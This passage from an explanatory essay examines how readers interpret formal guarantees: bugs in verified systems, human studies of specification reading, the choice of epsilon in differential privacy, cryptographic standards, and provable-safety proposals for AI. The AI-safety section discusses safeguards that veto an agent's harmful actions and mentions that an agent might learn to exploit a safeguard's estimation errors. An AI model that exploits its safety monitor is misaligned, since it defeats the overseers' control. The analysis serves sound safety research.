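The machine code for the same function can differ considerably between processors. Leip compares two versions of the function that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version that glibc selects for one x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Many memory errors come from the library's source code and would appear on any processor, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about x86, but it is not a proof about x86 because the machine code is different.

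The security companies Zellic and V12 are working on x86 directly. Their first published proof covers a complete run of one program, but it assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that always grants requests for memory, and no interference from outside. The theorem also allows the program to crash before its main part begins. Leip states these conditions openly, but someone who read only "covers the behavior end to end" would not expect them.

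The engineer's main risks come from the processor, the threads and the choice of functions, none of which is expressed as a number. The 64-megabyte limit is therefore probably not the most important part of the theorem.

### What went wrong in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems built as research prototypes and verified with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when messages get lost or a computer fails. The researchers read the code and documentation, and ran the systems under simulated faults such as duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes. They found 16 bugs.

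| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | If Verdi crashed while saving a new copy of its data, it could lose the old copy too |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong time could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's client programs could never fail |
| Distributed protocols, the main target of the proofs | 0 | |

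Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Of the 11, five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved resource limits. One of the resource bugs arose in code generated from the verified program itself, which ran out of stack memory because the proof did not cover stack use.

The specification bug in IronFleet was a missing requirement that the server not carry out the same request twice. A client that gets no reply usually sends its request again, and carrying it out twice matters if the request is a payment. IronFleet handled repeated requests correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, the program still passed verification.

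IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission, and that they didn't take "linearizability", the property they had proved, to include carrying out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues counted the omission as a bug because most applications expect this protection. Since the two groups of specialists interpreted the term differently, ordinary users could easily misunderstand what had been proved.

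The lack of protocol bugs is strong evidence that the proofs worked. Distributed protocols are notoriously hard to program, and Fonseca and colleagues found many bugs even in mature unverified systems. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, also had no bugs in its connecting code.

Later cases mostly fit the same pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specification and proof code, and one of them was a false proof about how a program turns data into bytes.

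Another was a wrong constant in the specification for ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) explains that this specification defined correctness for the library's whole decompression procedure. A proof that the code matched it would have confirmed the wrong calculation.

Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which has been in a public dispute with Cryspen, the developer of libcrux, over how Cryspen handled its bug reports. The dispute is a reason to read the accusations of bad faith cautiously, but others can check a wrong constant for themselves. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that not all of libcrux is verified and that the code repository documents which parts are. A careful customer could have found this out, but someone who heard only that the library was "formally verified" would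 probably have assumed that the verification covered more of it.

The blockchain industry has had a similar case. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. (The "chips" are software components.) Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later had to explain that the verification had covered strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

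Programs with AI-written proofs can still have bugs in code the proofs don't cover. A team of ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib written in the language Lean. The blog kirancodes.me describes two bugs, one in a lean-zip file reader that the agents had proved nothing about, and the other in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume is correct.

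None of these counts gives the failure rate of verified software, because the researchers deliberately chose systems where they might find failures. Verification has also caught problems that other methods missed. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* says that a proof about part of the Monad blockchain's code exposed undefined behaviour that an ordinary review by Claude had overlooked. It also warns that a proof about a design can miss bugs if the code departs from the design.

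### Can people read specifications?

If the faults are mainly in specifications and assumptions, someone has to read them critically. Researchers often claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of notations for rules about time. None had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

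They then ran a test with signal temporal logic, which engineers use for robots and other machines that move. One formula they quote from earlier work includes the condition G[470,491](z < 1.69). G stands for "globally", and the condition means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. With F, for "finally", z would only have to be below 1.69 at least once in that period.

The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from formal methods research groups. They learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who stand still. After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications for the blue team's movements. They had to choose one of three answers:

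- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- no plan can meet it;
- some plan that meets it loses.

Participants earned $5, plus 67 cents for each correct answer and a $25 bonus for the best score. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, a rule might require blue to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20, but not forbid it to pass through a red square. Both safe and fatal routes would then meet the rule. A reviewer who thinks only of the safe route makes the dangerous mistake of approving the specification.

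The researchers also showed specifications in indented English and as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of the errors. Participants also didn't make significantly more mistakes on longer and more deeply nested formulas, though all the specifications were short compared with those for a real robot.

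Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (rank correlation 0.28), but their scores varied widely. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The experiment is a limited guide to professional practice. The game was new to everyone, a wrong answer cost 67 cents, and specialists in formal methods don't necessarily spend much time checking specifications by hand. Someone who has worked with one aircraft system for years might do much better.

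*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, tested whether active learning would help, with people working through problems instead of only reading about them. Average accuracy was 65%, but it did not differ significantly between participants who had active learning, those who had active learning plus feedback, and those who had neither. The higher average is therefore no evidence that the teaching method worked.

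In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who already had training, both students on an applied logic course at an American university and researchers with experience of linear temporal logic, a related notation that orders events but doesn't use clock times. According to Siu and colleagues, participants translated formulas into English fairly well but made many errors when translating English into formulas. They misunderstood "finally" and "until", and left out "globally" or "finally" or added them by accident.

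Such slips can change what a specification requires. In linear temporal logic, the formula "locked" requires a door to be locked only at the first moment, while "globally locked" requires it at every moment. "Red until pressed" requires a light to stay red until somebody presses a button, and requires that somebody eventually presses it. It doesn't require the light to change afterwards, though the English phrase implies that it will.

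Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than Siu's, but their task had only two possible answers and involved one sequence rather than every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of the same bias, with participants doing worse on sequences that broke the formula.

Earlier experiments on Z, a notation for describing software, found a similar gap between reading symbols and understanding their consequences. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a verification course were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Vinter and colleagues found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them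 correctly.

Expertise therefore improves performance but doesn't make it reliable. None of these experiments tested professional engineers on their own systems, and those engineers are presumably the best reviewers. But the experiments are the best available evidence, and they suggest that people are worst at the most important task, which is noticing what a specification fails to forbid.

### When language models write the specification

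Specifications matter more now that AI models can write proofs easily. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficult work has moved to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in libcrux and IronFleet support it.

Language models make easily overlooked mistakes when they write specifications. *VERINA* (2025), a set of test problems for models that write verified code, gives an example of a function that takes a list and a number k. The correct specification allows k to equal the number of distinct items in the list, but a model wrote "<" instead of "≤", which requires k to be smaller. A proof based on the model's version could be valid but would not cover the case where the two are equal. The benchmark detected the error with a test case that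 the specification should have accepted.

A model can also produce a proof of almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where "ensures" clauses state what the code guarantees. If the model leaves these clauses out, the verifier may accept the code without proving anything useful about what it does. The paper proposes a simple automatic filter that requires at least one "ensures" clause to refer to a definition in the separate specification. The filter still accepts a definition that is true of every number, and it can't check whether the specification matches what the customer wanted.

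Siu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether people would catch these errors. Their participants tended to approve bad specifications, even though these were short and designed by people for the experiment. A reviewer with hundreds of plausible specifications from a language model, each with a valid proof, would probably do no better.

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty by testing a specification instead of reading it. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program, for example by deleting a statement or changing a condition, and then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not cover the part that the tool changed. This test would expose the omission in IronFleet without anyone having to notice a missing line of logic.

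Another approach is to have people judge examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who can't write temporal logic instead labels sample runs of a system as acceptable or unacceptable, and the software discards every candidate formula inconsistent with those labels. If each label eliminated half of the candidates, 20 labels would be enough to pick one from a million.

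This way, the user judges individual runs instead of having to consider every possible run, which Siu's participants found very hard. It works only if the right formula is among the candidates and the user labels the runs correctly. With the ACAS Xu property, an engineer who saw an aircraft approaching at −179 degrees would say that the network must give an alert, which would reveal the gap in the heading condition.

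## Can the parameters be translated, or set by experts on others' behalf?

Engineers can specify a property by labeling sample runs of a system, without reading the property's formula. Researchers have similarly tried to spare people from interpreting epsilon by converting it into money, an attacker's success rate or a risk for each person in the data. Experts could instead choose epsilon for everybody, as standards bodies do with the lengths of encryption keys.

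### Epsilon as a payment

Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, treat the choice as a bargain between an analyst who wants accurate results and participants who want compensation for their risk. Let E be the harm a person expects from the study even if they stay out of it, meaning the cost of the harm times its probability. Joining can raise the probability of any harm that comes from the published results by a factor of at most e^ε. The person's expected cost therefore rises by at most (e^ε − 1)E. If the analyst pays this amount to each of N participants from a budget B, then

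(e^ε − 1) · E · N ≤ B.

A smaller epsilon makes each participant cheaper, but it also adds noise, so the analyst may need more participants.

An analyst with $30,000 wants to estimate a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants and an epsilon of 0.0083 would be accurate enough. If the data are about smoking, participants may fear that their insurer will raise their premium by $1,274, and may put the chance of this at 20% even if they don't take part. Their expected cost, E, is then $254.80. Each participant must be paid $2.13, for a total of more than $42,000, and Hsu and colleagues found no other combination of epsilon and N that fits the budget. For a study of film ratings, Hsu and colleagues value the harm at $2,500 and its probability at 1 in 10,000, so E is 25 cents and the payments total about $40.

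Dollars and probabilities are easier to discuss than epsilon, but the answer depends heavily on guesses. By the same formulas, the smoking study becomes affordable with 30,000 participants if people estimate the insurer's chance of finding out at 19% instead of 20%. For the film study with 20,000 participants, any epsilon from 0.0083 to about 1.9 satisfies both the budget and the accuracy target, so the method doesn't pick out one value.

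Hsu and colleagues also calculate that the film study would cost less than one without differential privacy, which would need only 115 participants but would have to pay each of them $5 to compensate for the greater risk. That comparison leaves out payment for participants' time. Adding a dollar each for time would bring the cost of the differentially private study to about $20,000 and the other to about $700.

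### Epsilon as an attacker's success rate

An organisation can also set the noise without choosing an epsilon, by starting from the attack it wants to prevent. In the employee survey described earlier, a manager tries to tell from a noisy count whether one employee answered no. If the company uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the manager's best guess is right with probability Φ(1/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To hold the manager to 60%, the company needs a σ of about 2. If it repeats the survey every month for a year and the employee's answer stays the same, it needs √12 times as much noise each month, a σ of about 6.8.

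Gaussian noise is usually reported with one epsilon and one delta, which hides how well it works. It can instead be reported with the Gaussian parameter μ. A computation has parameter μ if telling whether a person's data were used is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the survey, μ is 1/σ. The table assumes an attacker who starts out 50% sure, and a delta of one in 100,000.

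| μ | Attacker's best success rate | Epsilon for the same noise | Success rate that this epsilon and delta would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 2.0 | 88% |
| 1 | 69% | 4.4 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 84% | 10.0 | over 99.99% |

Someone who sees only an epsilon of 10 has to assume that an attacker could be nearly certain, even though the noise limits the attacker to 84%. The loss can also lead a company to add too much noise. If it used epsilon and delta to aim for a limit of 60%, it would choose a σ of about 8.5, more than four times what it needs.

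Nanayakkara and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their registry prototype, and two asked for the full set of epsilon and delta pairs for this reason. One called a single pair "a really poor representation of privacy guarantees" for working out the risk of an attack. With the full set, or with μ when the noise is Gaussian, a specialist can calculate an attack's best detection rate at every false positive rate.

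The whole curve matters because a single success rate can also mislead. At a μ of 0.5, the attacker is right about 60% of the time on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. But an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can detect 3.4% of the people who are present, over three times as many as by guessing. Most people can understand what the guarantee limits more easily from a success rate than from epsilon, but the organisation still has to decide whether 60% is acceptable.

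### A risk for each person

Any limit that applies to everyone hides differences between the people in a dataset. In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) propose an indicator for each person, the expected distance between the published result and the true result without that person's record. In a count with Laplace noise, removing someone who was counted changes the true count by 1, and removing anyone else changes nothing. At an epsilon of 5, the indicator is about 1.0 for people in the count and 0.2 for the rest. At 0.5, it is 2.2 and 2.0, so the two groups are almost equally exposed.

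The indicator rises as protection improves, because more noise moves the published result further from whatever it is compared with. A manager can therefore use it to compare people's risks at a single value of epsilon, but not to measure how large anyone's risk is. A manager who read a higher number as greater danger would choose weaker protection by mistake.

Zhu and Castro Fernandez tested whether the risk indicator helps people choose epsilon. They recruited 100 people online who had degrees and a background in computing or mathematics, gave them a short tutorial, and kept the 56 who passed a quiz. They did not require experience managing private data. For each of two counting tasks, participants set epsilon on a slider from 0.5 to 5, with instructions to protect the people in the data while keeping the answers as accurate as possible. All participants saw the range of likely results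 at each setting, and the 27 in the treatment group also saw a plot of the risk indicator's range.

In each task, 19 of these 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the 29 people in the control group spread their choices much more widely. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.005). Zhu and Castro Fernandez conclude that the indicator helped, reasoning that people with the same training and task should give similar answers.

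The choices clearly changed, but the experiment doesn't show that they improved, because it had no correct answer to compare them with. A slider with 2 marked as "recommended" would probably have made the choices more consistent too. When another 20 people saw the same indicator as histograms instead of ranges, eight of them chose between 3.5 and 4.5 in the second task. This may be because a histogram shows most people at low risk, which makes the few at high risk easier to overlook. If the chart format can double the epsilon people choose, their choices may reflect the format instead of a preference they already had.

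An epsilon chosen by looking at people's records can itself reveal something about them, so the data holder has to keep it secret or use extra privacy budget to publish it. Zhu and Castro Fernandez set this extra budget to 1 in their experiments on publishing epsilon.

### What a better display can teach

Nanayakkara, Bater and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in Differentially Private Data Releases*, used tasks with correct answers to study their tool, ViP. As the user moves a slider for epsilon, one chart shows where the noisy result is likely to fall, using dots that each represent a 4% chance, and another shows the risk of disclosure. Sixteen American research practitioners, who had worked with sensitive data but didn't know differential privacy, did similar tasks with ViP and with a spreadsheet that gave the same kind of information as numbers.

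Participants read uncertainty more accurately with ViP than with the spreadsheet. When they estimated the probability that a result would exceed some value, their average error was 13 percentage points smaller. They were also much better at judging how much the noise would widen a confidence interval. In one question, where the correct answer was a factor of 2.1, the average error was 0.1 with ViP and 1.69 with the spreadsheet.

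ViP made no clear difference on the task closest to choosing a level of privacy, in which participants set epsilon so that the risk equalled a given percentage. Participants did slightly worse with ViP when comparing two noisy results, because they misread the dots. They still felt more confident with ViP, by 2.3 points on a scale of 10.

The researchers supplied the target risk, so the experiment didn't test whether participants could choose one. In an earlier round with six health professionals, all six could meet a risk target, but three were confused or worried about what the percentage meant in practice. Like the odds in Weiss and colleagues' survey, the percentage shrinks as the dataset grows, even if epsilon stays the same.

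Nanayakkara, Bater and colleagues conclude that users may need guidance on how much risk is appropriate and suggest marking legal or organisational limits on the slider. That would help only if somebody with the authority to set those limits had done so.

### Why hardly anyone chooses a key length

Encryption depends on key length, a parameter that most of its users couldn't interpret either. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 40-bit key takes 18 minutes, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10²² years. People who send encrypted messages don't need to know this, because standards bodies and software developers have already chosen the length.

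Judson and Feigenbaum attribute this to a rare feature of cryptography, that one answer can be good enough for everybody. Cryptographers broadly agree to assume an attacker who is clever and well funded but has limited time and computing power. They publish estimates of how much computation the best known attack needs, so anyone with the expertise can check whether a parameter leaves enough margin. An authority, often NIST, turns the estimates into a standard and revises it when attacks improve.

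NIST's search for encryption that could resist quantum computers is an example of this process. Teams submitted designs and attacked each other's. After outsiders found better attacks on one submission, Rainbow, its developers increased its parameters slightly, and after a further attack they argued that it still met the requirements. Ward Beullens then broke it in a weekend on a laptop, and NIST didn't select it. Another design, SIKE, had reached the fourth round when two researchers used a decades-old mathematical result to break it on a laptop within a day. Both designs failed before anyone had to rely on a NIST standard based on either.

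Delegation can also fail because of who chooses the parameters. The short keys in exported American software were deliberately weak. Specialists knew this, but a customer abroad saw only that the product used encryption.

The failure of Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers that NIST had standardised, was harder to detect. The standard included two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever generated the points could have kept a secret number linking them and used it to predict future outputs from a small sample of earlier ones. Judson and Feigenbaum report that this almost certainly happened, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) is widely believed to have been responsible. Even experts couldn't tell from the published points whether someone held the secret number. Users of a standard therefore need an authority that wants them to be safe, and outsiders need to be able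 to check how it chose the numbers.

### The discoveries of November and December 2026

Two sets of discoveries by AI models have recently tested this arrangement. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, the basis of most of the new quantum-resistant standards. One describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems whose running time grows far more slowly than exponentially. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the findings were theoretical and did not threaten current systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

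Delegation worked well here, without ordinary users having to understand the technical details. The results were public, independent experts worked out what they meant for the standards in use, and the responsible authority responded within days.

The other discoveries are secret. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The three bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had made such discoveries and said the newer standards were unaffected, but named no algorithms.

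Secrecy may well be right while vulnerable systems remain in use, since a published attack would help criminals first. But it removes the public estimate of the resources an attack would need. A hospital or bank can follow the advice to switch without understanding it, but it can't judge how much to spend on switching quickly. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new.

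In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government. Dual_EC is an obvious reason to be wary of unexplained instructions from the NSA, but here the agency is telling the government's own classified networks to move first, and the replacements came from an open international competition. The greater risk may be to future estimates, because outsiders can't check the parameters if they can't study attacks. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the AI companies' cryptographic research and proposed rules for resuming it.

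### How close is privacy to having a standard?

NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, Special Publication 800-226 by Near, Darais and colleagues, explain how to evaluate a guarantee, including its epsilon, its unit of privacy and who adds the noise. They help readers detect misleading claims, but they do not specify which epsilon an organisation may use for which data.

Other proposals would have organisations publish their choices so that norms can develop. Dwork and colleagues proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" that would record the chosen values and the reasons for them. A prototype opened in 2025 alongside a proposal for NIST to host such a registry. Nanayakkara and colleagues built a related version with three tiers of entries. The lowest tier gives only basic facts about the product, the middle tier adds epsilon and the unit of privacy, and the top tier also explains the calculation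 and the justification. Ten of the 21 entries in this version reached the top tier.

The practitioners who tried it thought precedents would help them persuade legal teams and managers. One said they would aim for parameters in the strongest 5% or 10% if accuracy allowed. If enough organisations did this, published values would gradually fall. But another practitioner warned that copying can entrench poor values. Practitioners also judged deployments with more detailed entries to be better, although the researchers had told them that the tiers measured only transparency.

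A registry may also fail to attract the deployments that most need scrutiny. Participants expected some organisations to stay out for fear of criticism or regulators, or because an entry would reveal that they collect sensitive data. One participant suggested that the registry should list values that an authority such as NIST considers "very strong", but Nanayakkara and colleagues note that experts mostly don't agree on such values.

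The 12 specialists interviewed for *We Need a Standard* agreed that a privacy label modelled on food labels should state epsilon, delta and the unit of privacy, but they reached limited consensus on normal ranges for some parameters. A food label that lists six grams of salt is useful partly because health authorities publish a recommended daily limit. Without an equivalent for epsilon, a privacy label would help specialists compare deployments, but most other people would learn very little from it.

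### Can one epsilon suit everybody?

Judson and Feigenbaum doubt that parameters like epsilon can be standardised in the way key lengths are, because the right value may depend on the application. An example from Hsu and colleagues supports this doubt. A program publishes a targeted person's true record 99% of the time if that person is in the data, and a random record otherwise. Its epsilon is about 14 if there are a million possible records, about 9 for student records with 8,000 possible values, and 3.9 for a single yes/no answer. A universal ceiling of 10 would therefore allow a school to publish a targeted student's full record 99% of the time.

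Safety margins also have greater drawbacks in privacy than in encryption. Doubling the key length of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, from 128 to 256 bits adds four rounds of computation to the original ten and multiplies the work of guessing the key by 2¹²⁸. A standards body can be extremely cautious because hardly anyone loses by it. Halving epsilon doubles the Laplace noise in every published count, and people who need those counts will object, as the demographers did over the census. The people who supply data and the people who use it can reasonably want different epsilons, while honest users of encryption all want it to be unbreakable in practice.

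Epsilon has one advantage over key lengths. Faster computers make short keys easier to guess, but they don't weaken a differential privacy guarantee, which holds against unlimited computing power. A standard that required small values of epsilon would therefore not need tightening every decade.

The best reply to the objection is that a standard doesn't have to name one epsilon for every purpose. As Dwork and colleagues argued, small epsilons protect people whatever the data or the algorithm. A regulator could accept any system that keeps the total epsilon for all of a person's data below a low threshold, with a negligible delta. Anyone who exceeded the threshold would have to report how often attacks succeed and justify the epsilon they chose. The regulator could set different limits on attack success rates for, say, medical records and emoji. Specialists can calculate what each limit requires,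 but a legislature or a public body would have to choose the limits, because choosing them means weighing one group's privacy against another's need for accurate statistics.

Such a rule would leave the regulator a lot of work. With a threshold of 1, none of the deployments in the earlier table of reported values would pass automatically, because the few with an epsilon of 1 or less meet that limit only for a single query or a single day.

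## What would a provable alignment claim ask its readers to interpret?

A regulator who found epsilon too obscure might prefer to limit the probability of harm. Researchers have proposed such guarantees for advanced AI, usually under the name "provably safe". Provable alignment would go further, because alignment means making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7, and only a level 7 specification encodes everything that people might want in every context. Nobody has written a specification at that level, and current proposals aim to prove only that a system is unlikely to cause some defined harm.

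### What the proof contains

Under the guaranteed safe AI proposal, a developer supplies a world model, a safety specification and a verifier along with the AI system. If the system controls a power grid, the world model describes how the weather, the customers and the system's own actions affect the grid. The specification might require that a hospital almost never lose power for more than a minute, and the verifier calculates how likely the system is to break that rule within the world model.

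In the formal definition, the world model gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action, instead of a single one, so it doesn't have to predict everything exactly. For example, it might allow demand to rise by anything from 0 to 5% without specifying which increase is most likely, and the verifier must check every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since nobody can model it accurately. A wider range is more likely to include the truth, but fewer systems will pass the check.

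"Guarantee" can also mean several things. On Dalrymple and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, level 9 means a proved upper bound on the probability of failure. But their definition also allows an asymptotic guarantee, in which an estimate approaches a correct answer as computing time grows without limit. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, gives the example of a developer who could guarantee some firm bound after enough computation and currently expects that bound to be 1%. Someone who reads only "1%" can't tell whether it is a proved bound or an estimate that may still rise.

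### Harm to whom, for how long, and compared with what?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to build such systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, gives a sample specification. It requires a probability below one in ten thousand that the AI system harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

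The world model, not the formula, sets how long a run of the system lasts. The table shows the chance of at least one violation in a year of continuous operation, assuming the runs are independent and each just meets the limit.

| Length of one run | Chance of harm in a year |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.01% |
| One day | 3.6% |
| One hour | 58% |
| One minute | over 99.99% |

A limit on the probability of harming "anyone" counts one broken arm and a million deaths each as a single violation. Two systems with the same probability of harm could therefore differ enormously in expected damage. Regulators could avoid this with what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which sets a separate yearly limit for events of each size.

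Like epsilon, the sample specification limits only the extra harm compared with a baseline, here the AI system doing nothing. If the grid would fail without the system's intervention, the count excludes people the blackout would have hurt, even if the system injures them in some other way.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different baseline in an appendix. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a "default" utility that is normal for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a hospital system's choice leaves a patient at 0.6 when another choice would have led to 0.8. The choice causes harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The reported probability of harm therefore depends on a default that readers can't learn from the probability alone.

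A developer may prefer to state an AI agent's risk per action. A bound of one in a million per action allows a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, chance of at least one failure over a million independent actions, even though the bound sounds safe. Ten thousand copies of an agent that each take 100 actions a day would reach a million actions in one day. To keep their combined risk below 1% for a year, the bound would have to be about 3 in 100 billion per action.

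If the failures aren't independent, the total risk is even harder to infer from the per-action figure. A single hidden flaw might make every action fail together, leaving the total risk at one in a million. If no two failures can happen in the same million actions, the total could reach 100%. The 63% is a valid ceiling only if the bound holds for each action regardless of what happened before it. An approver therefore needs to know what unit the bound applies to and how the risks add up, just as with the unit of privacy and composition in differential privacy.

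### When the world model may be wrong

Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a billion, and experts think there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. The overall probability is then

0.99 × P(disaster if the model is right) + 0.01 × P(disaster if the model is wrong).

The proof keeps the first term below one in a billion but puts no limit on the second. If a wrong model leads to disaster one time in ten, the overall probability of disaster is about one in a thousand, a million times the claimed bound. At one time in ten thousand, it is still a thousand times the bound. Tightening the proof from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change either figure, while halving the chance of a wrong model would halve both.

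Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that when any estimate of a risk is very small, the chance that the calculation behind it rests on a mistake can be much larger than the estimate.

False assumptions also undermined some of the privacy and robustness guarantees described earlier, but those assumptions mostly concerned code and arithmetic, which an expert can inspect. A world model has to describe the world outside the computer, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. They argue that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that doubts about it weaken the final bound. This works for doubts that somebody has thought of and can quantify. Experts can only guess at the 1% in the example because it partly reflects doubts that nobody has thought of or can quantify.

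### A bound that allows for rival theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) includes some of this doubt in its theorem. It compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A vote could approve a dangerous action if the correct member is in the minority, so it is safer to listen to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible. The paper's method has five steps.

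1. List the possible theories and give each a prior weight, its plausibility before any data.
2. Update the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory only if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
4. For a proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
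5. Reject the action if that probability is above a threshold C.

Here is an invented case with three theories.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.1% |
| Y | 9% | 1% |
| Z | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.68%. An α of 0.05 excludes theory Z and gives an estimate of 1%, while an α of 0.005 keeps theory Z and gives an estimate of 50%. If C is 5%, the system may act under the first α but not the second, although the data and theories are the same.

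Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. By the theorem, if α is chosen to be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action. The observations don't have to be independent.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so it is hard to know whether α meets this condition. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.00001 if the true theory started with a weight of one in a thousand, and a thousand times smaller if it started at one in a million. If the true theory isn't on the list, no α is small enough. A second theorem, for independent observations, doesn't need α, but its bound holds only after some unspecified number of observations.

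Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent picked one of ten options without knowing how their features determined the reward. If the reward exceeded a limit, the game "exploded", which represented harm. They ran 10,000 games at each setting. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

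Even a safeguard that used the true probabilities often failed to prevent explosions when C was 0.1. That threshold allows a 10% risk on every turn, and 25 turns at that risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

For large values of α, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but for actions with a true 50% chance of harm they were usually too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. An official who saw only that record might approve a safeguard that fails on the more dangerous ones.

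The game had few enough theories for a computer to consider them all. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the weights with neural networks, which make errors that the theorem doesn't cover. They list as open problems how to correct for these errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

### Can anyone confirm a rate of one in a billion?

ARIA compared its planned guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Aviation is a precedent for regulating by numbers. American and European regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour.

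No manufacturer can show through test flights that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. If a system runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour, so demonstrating a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software.

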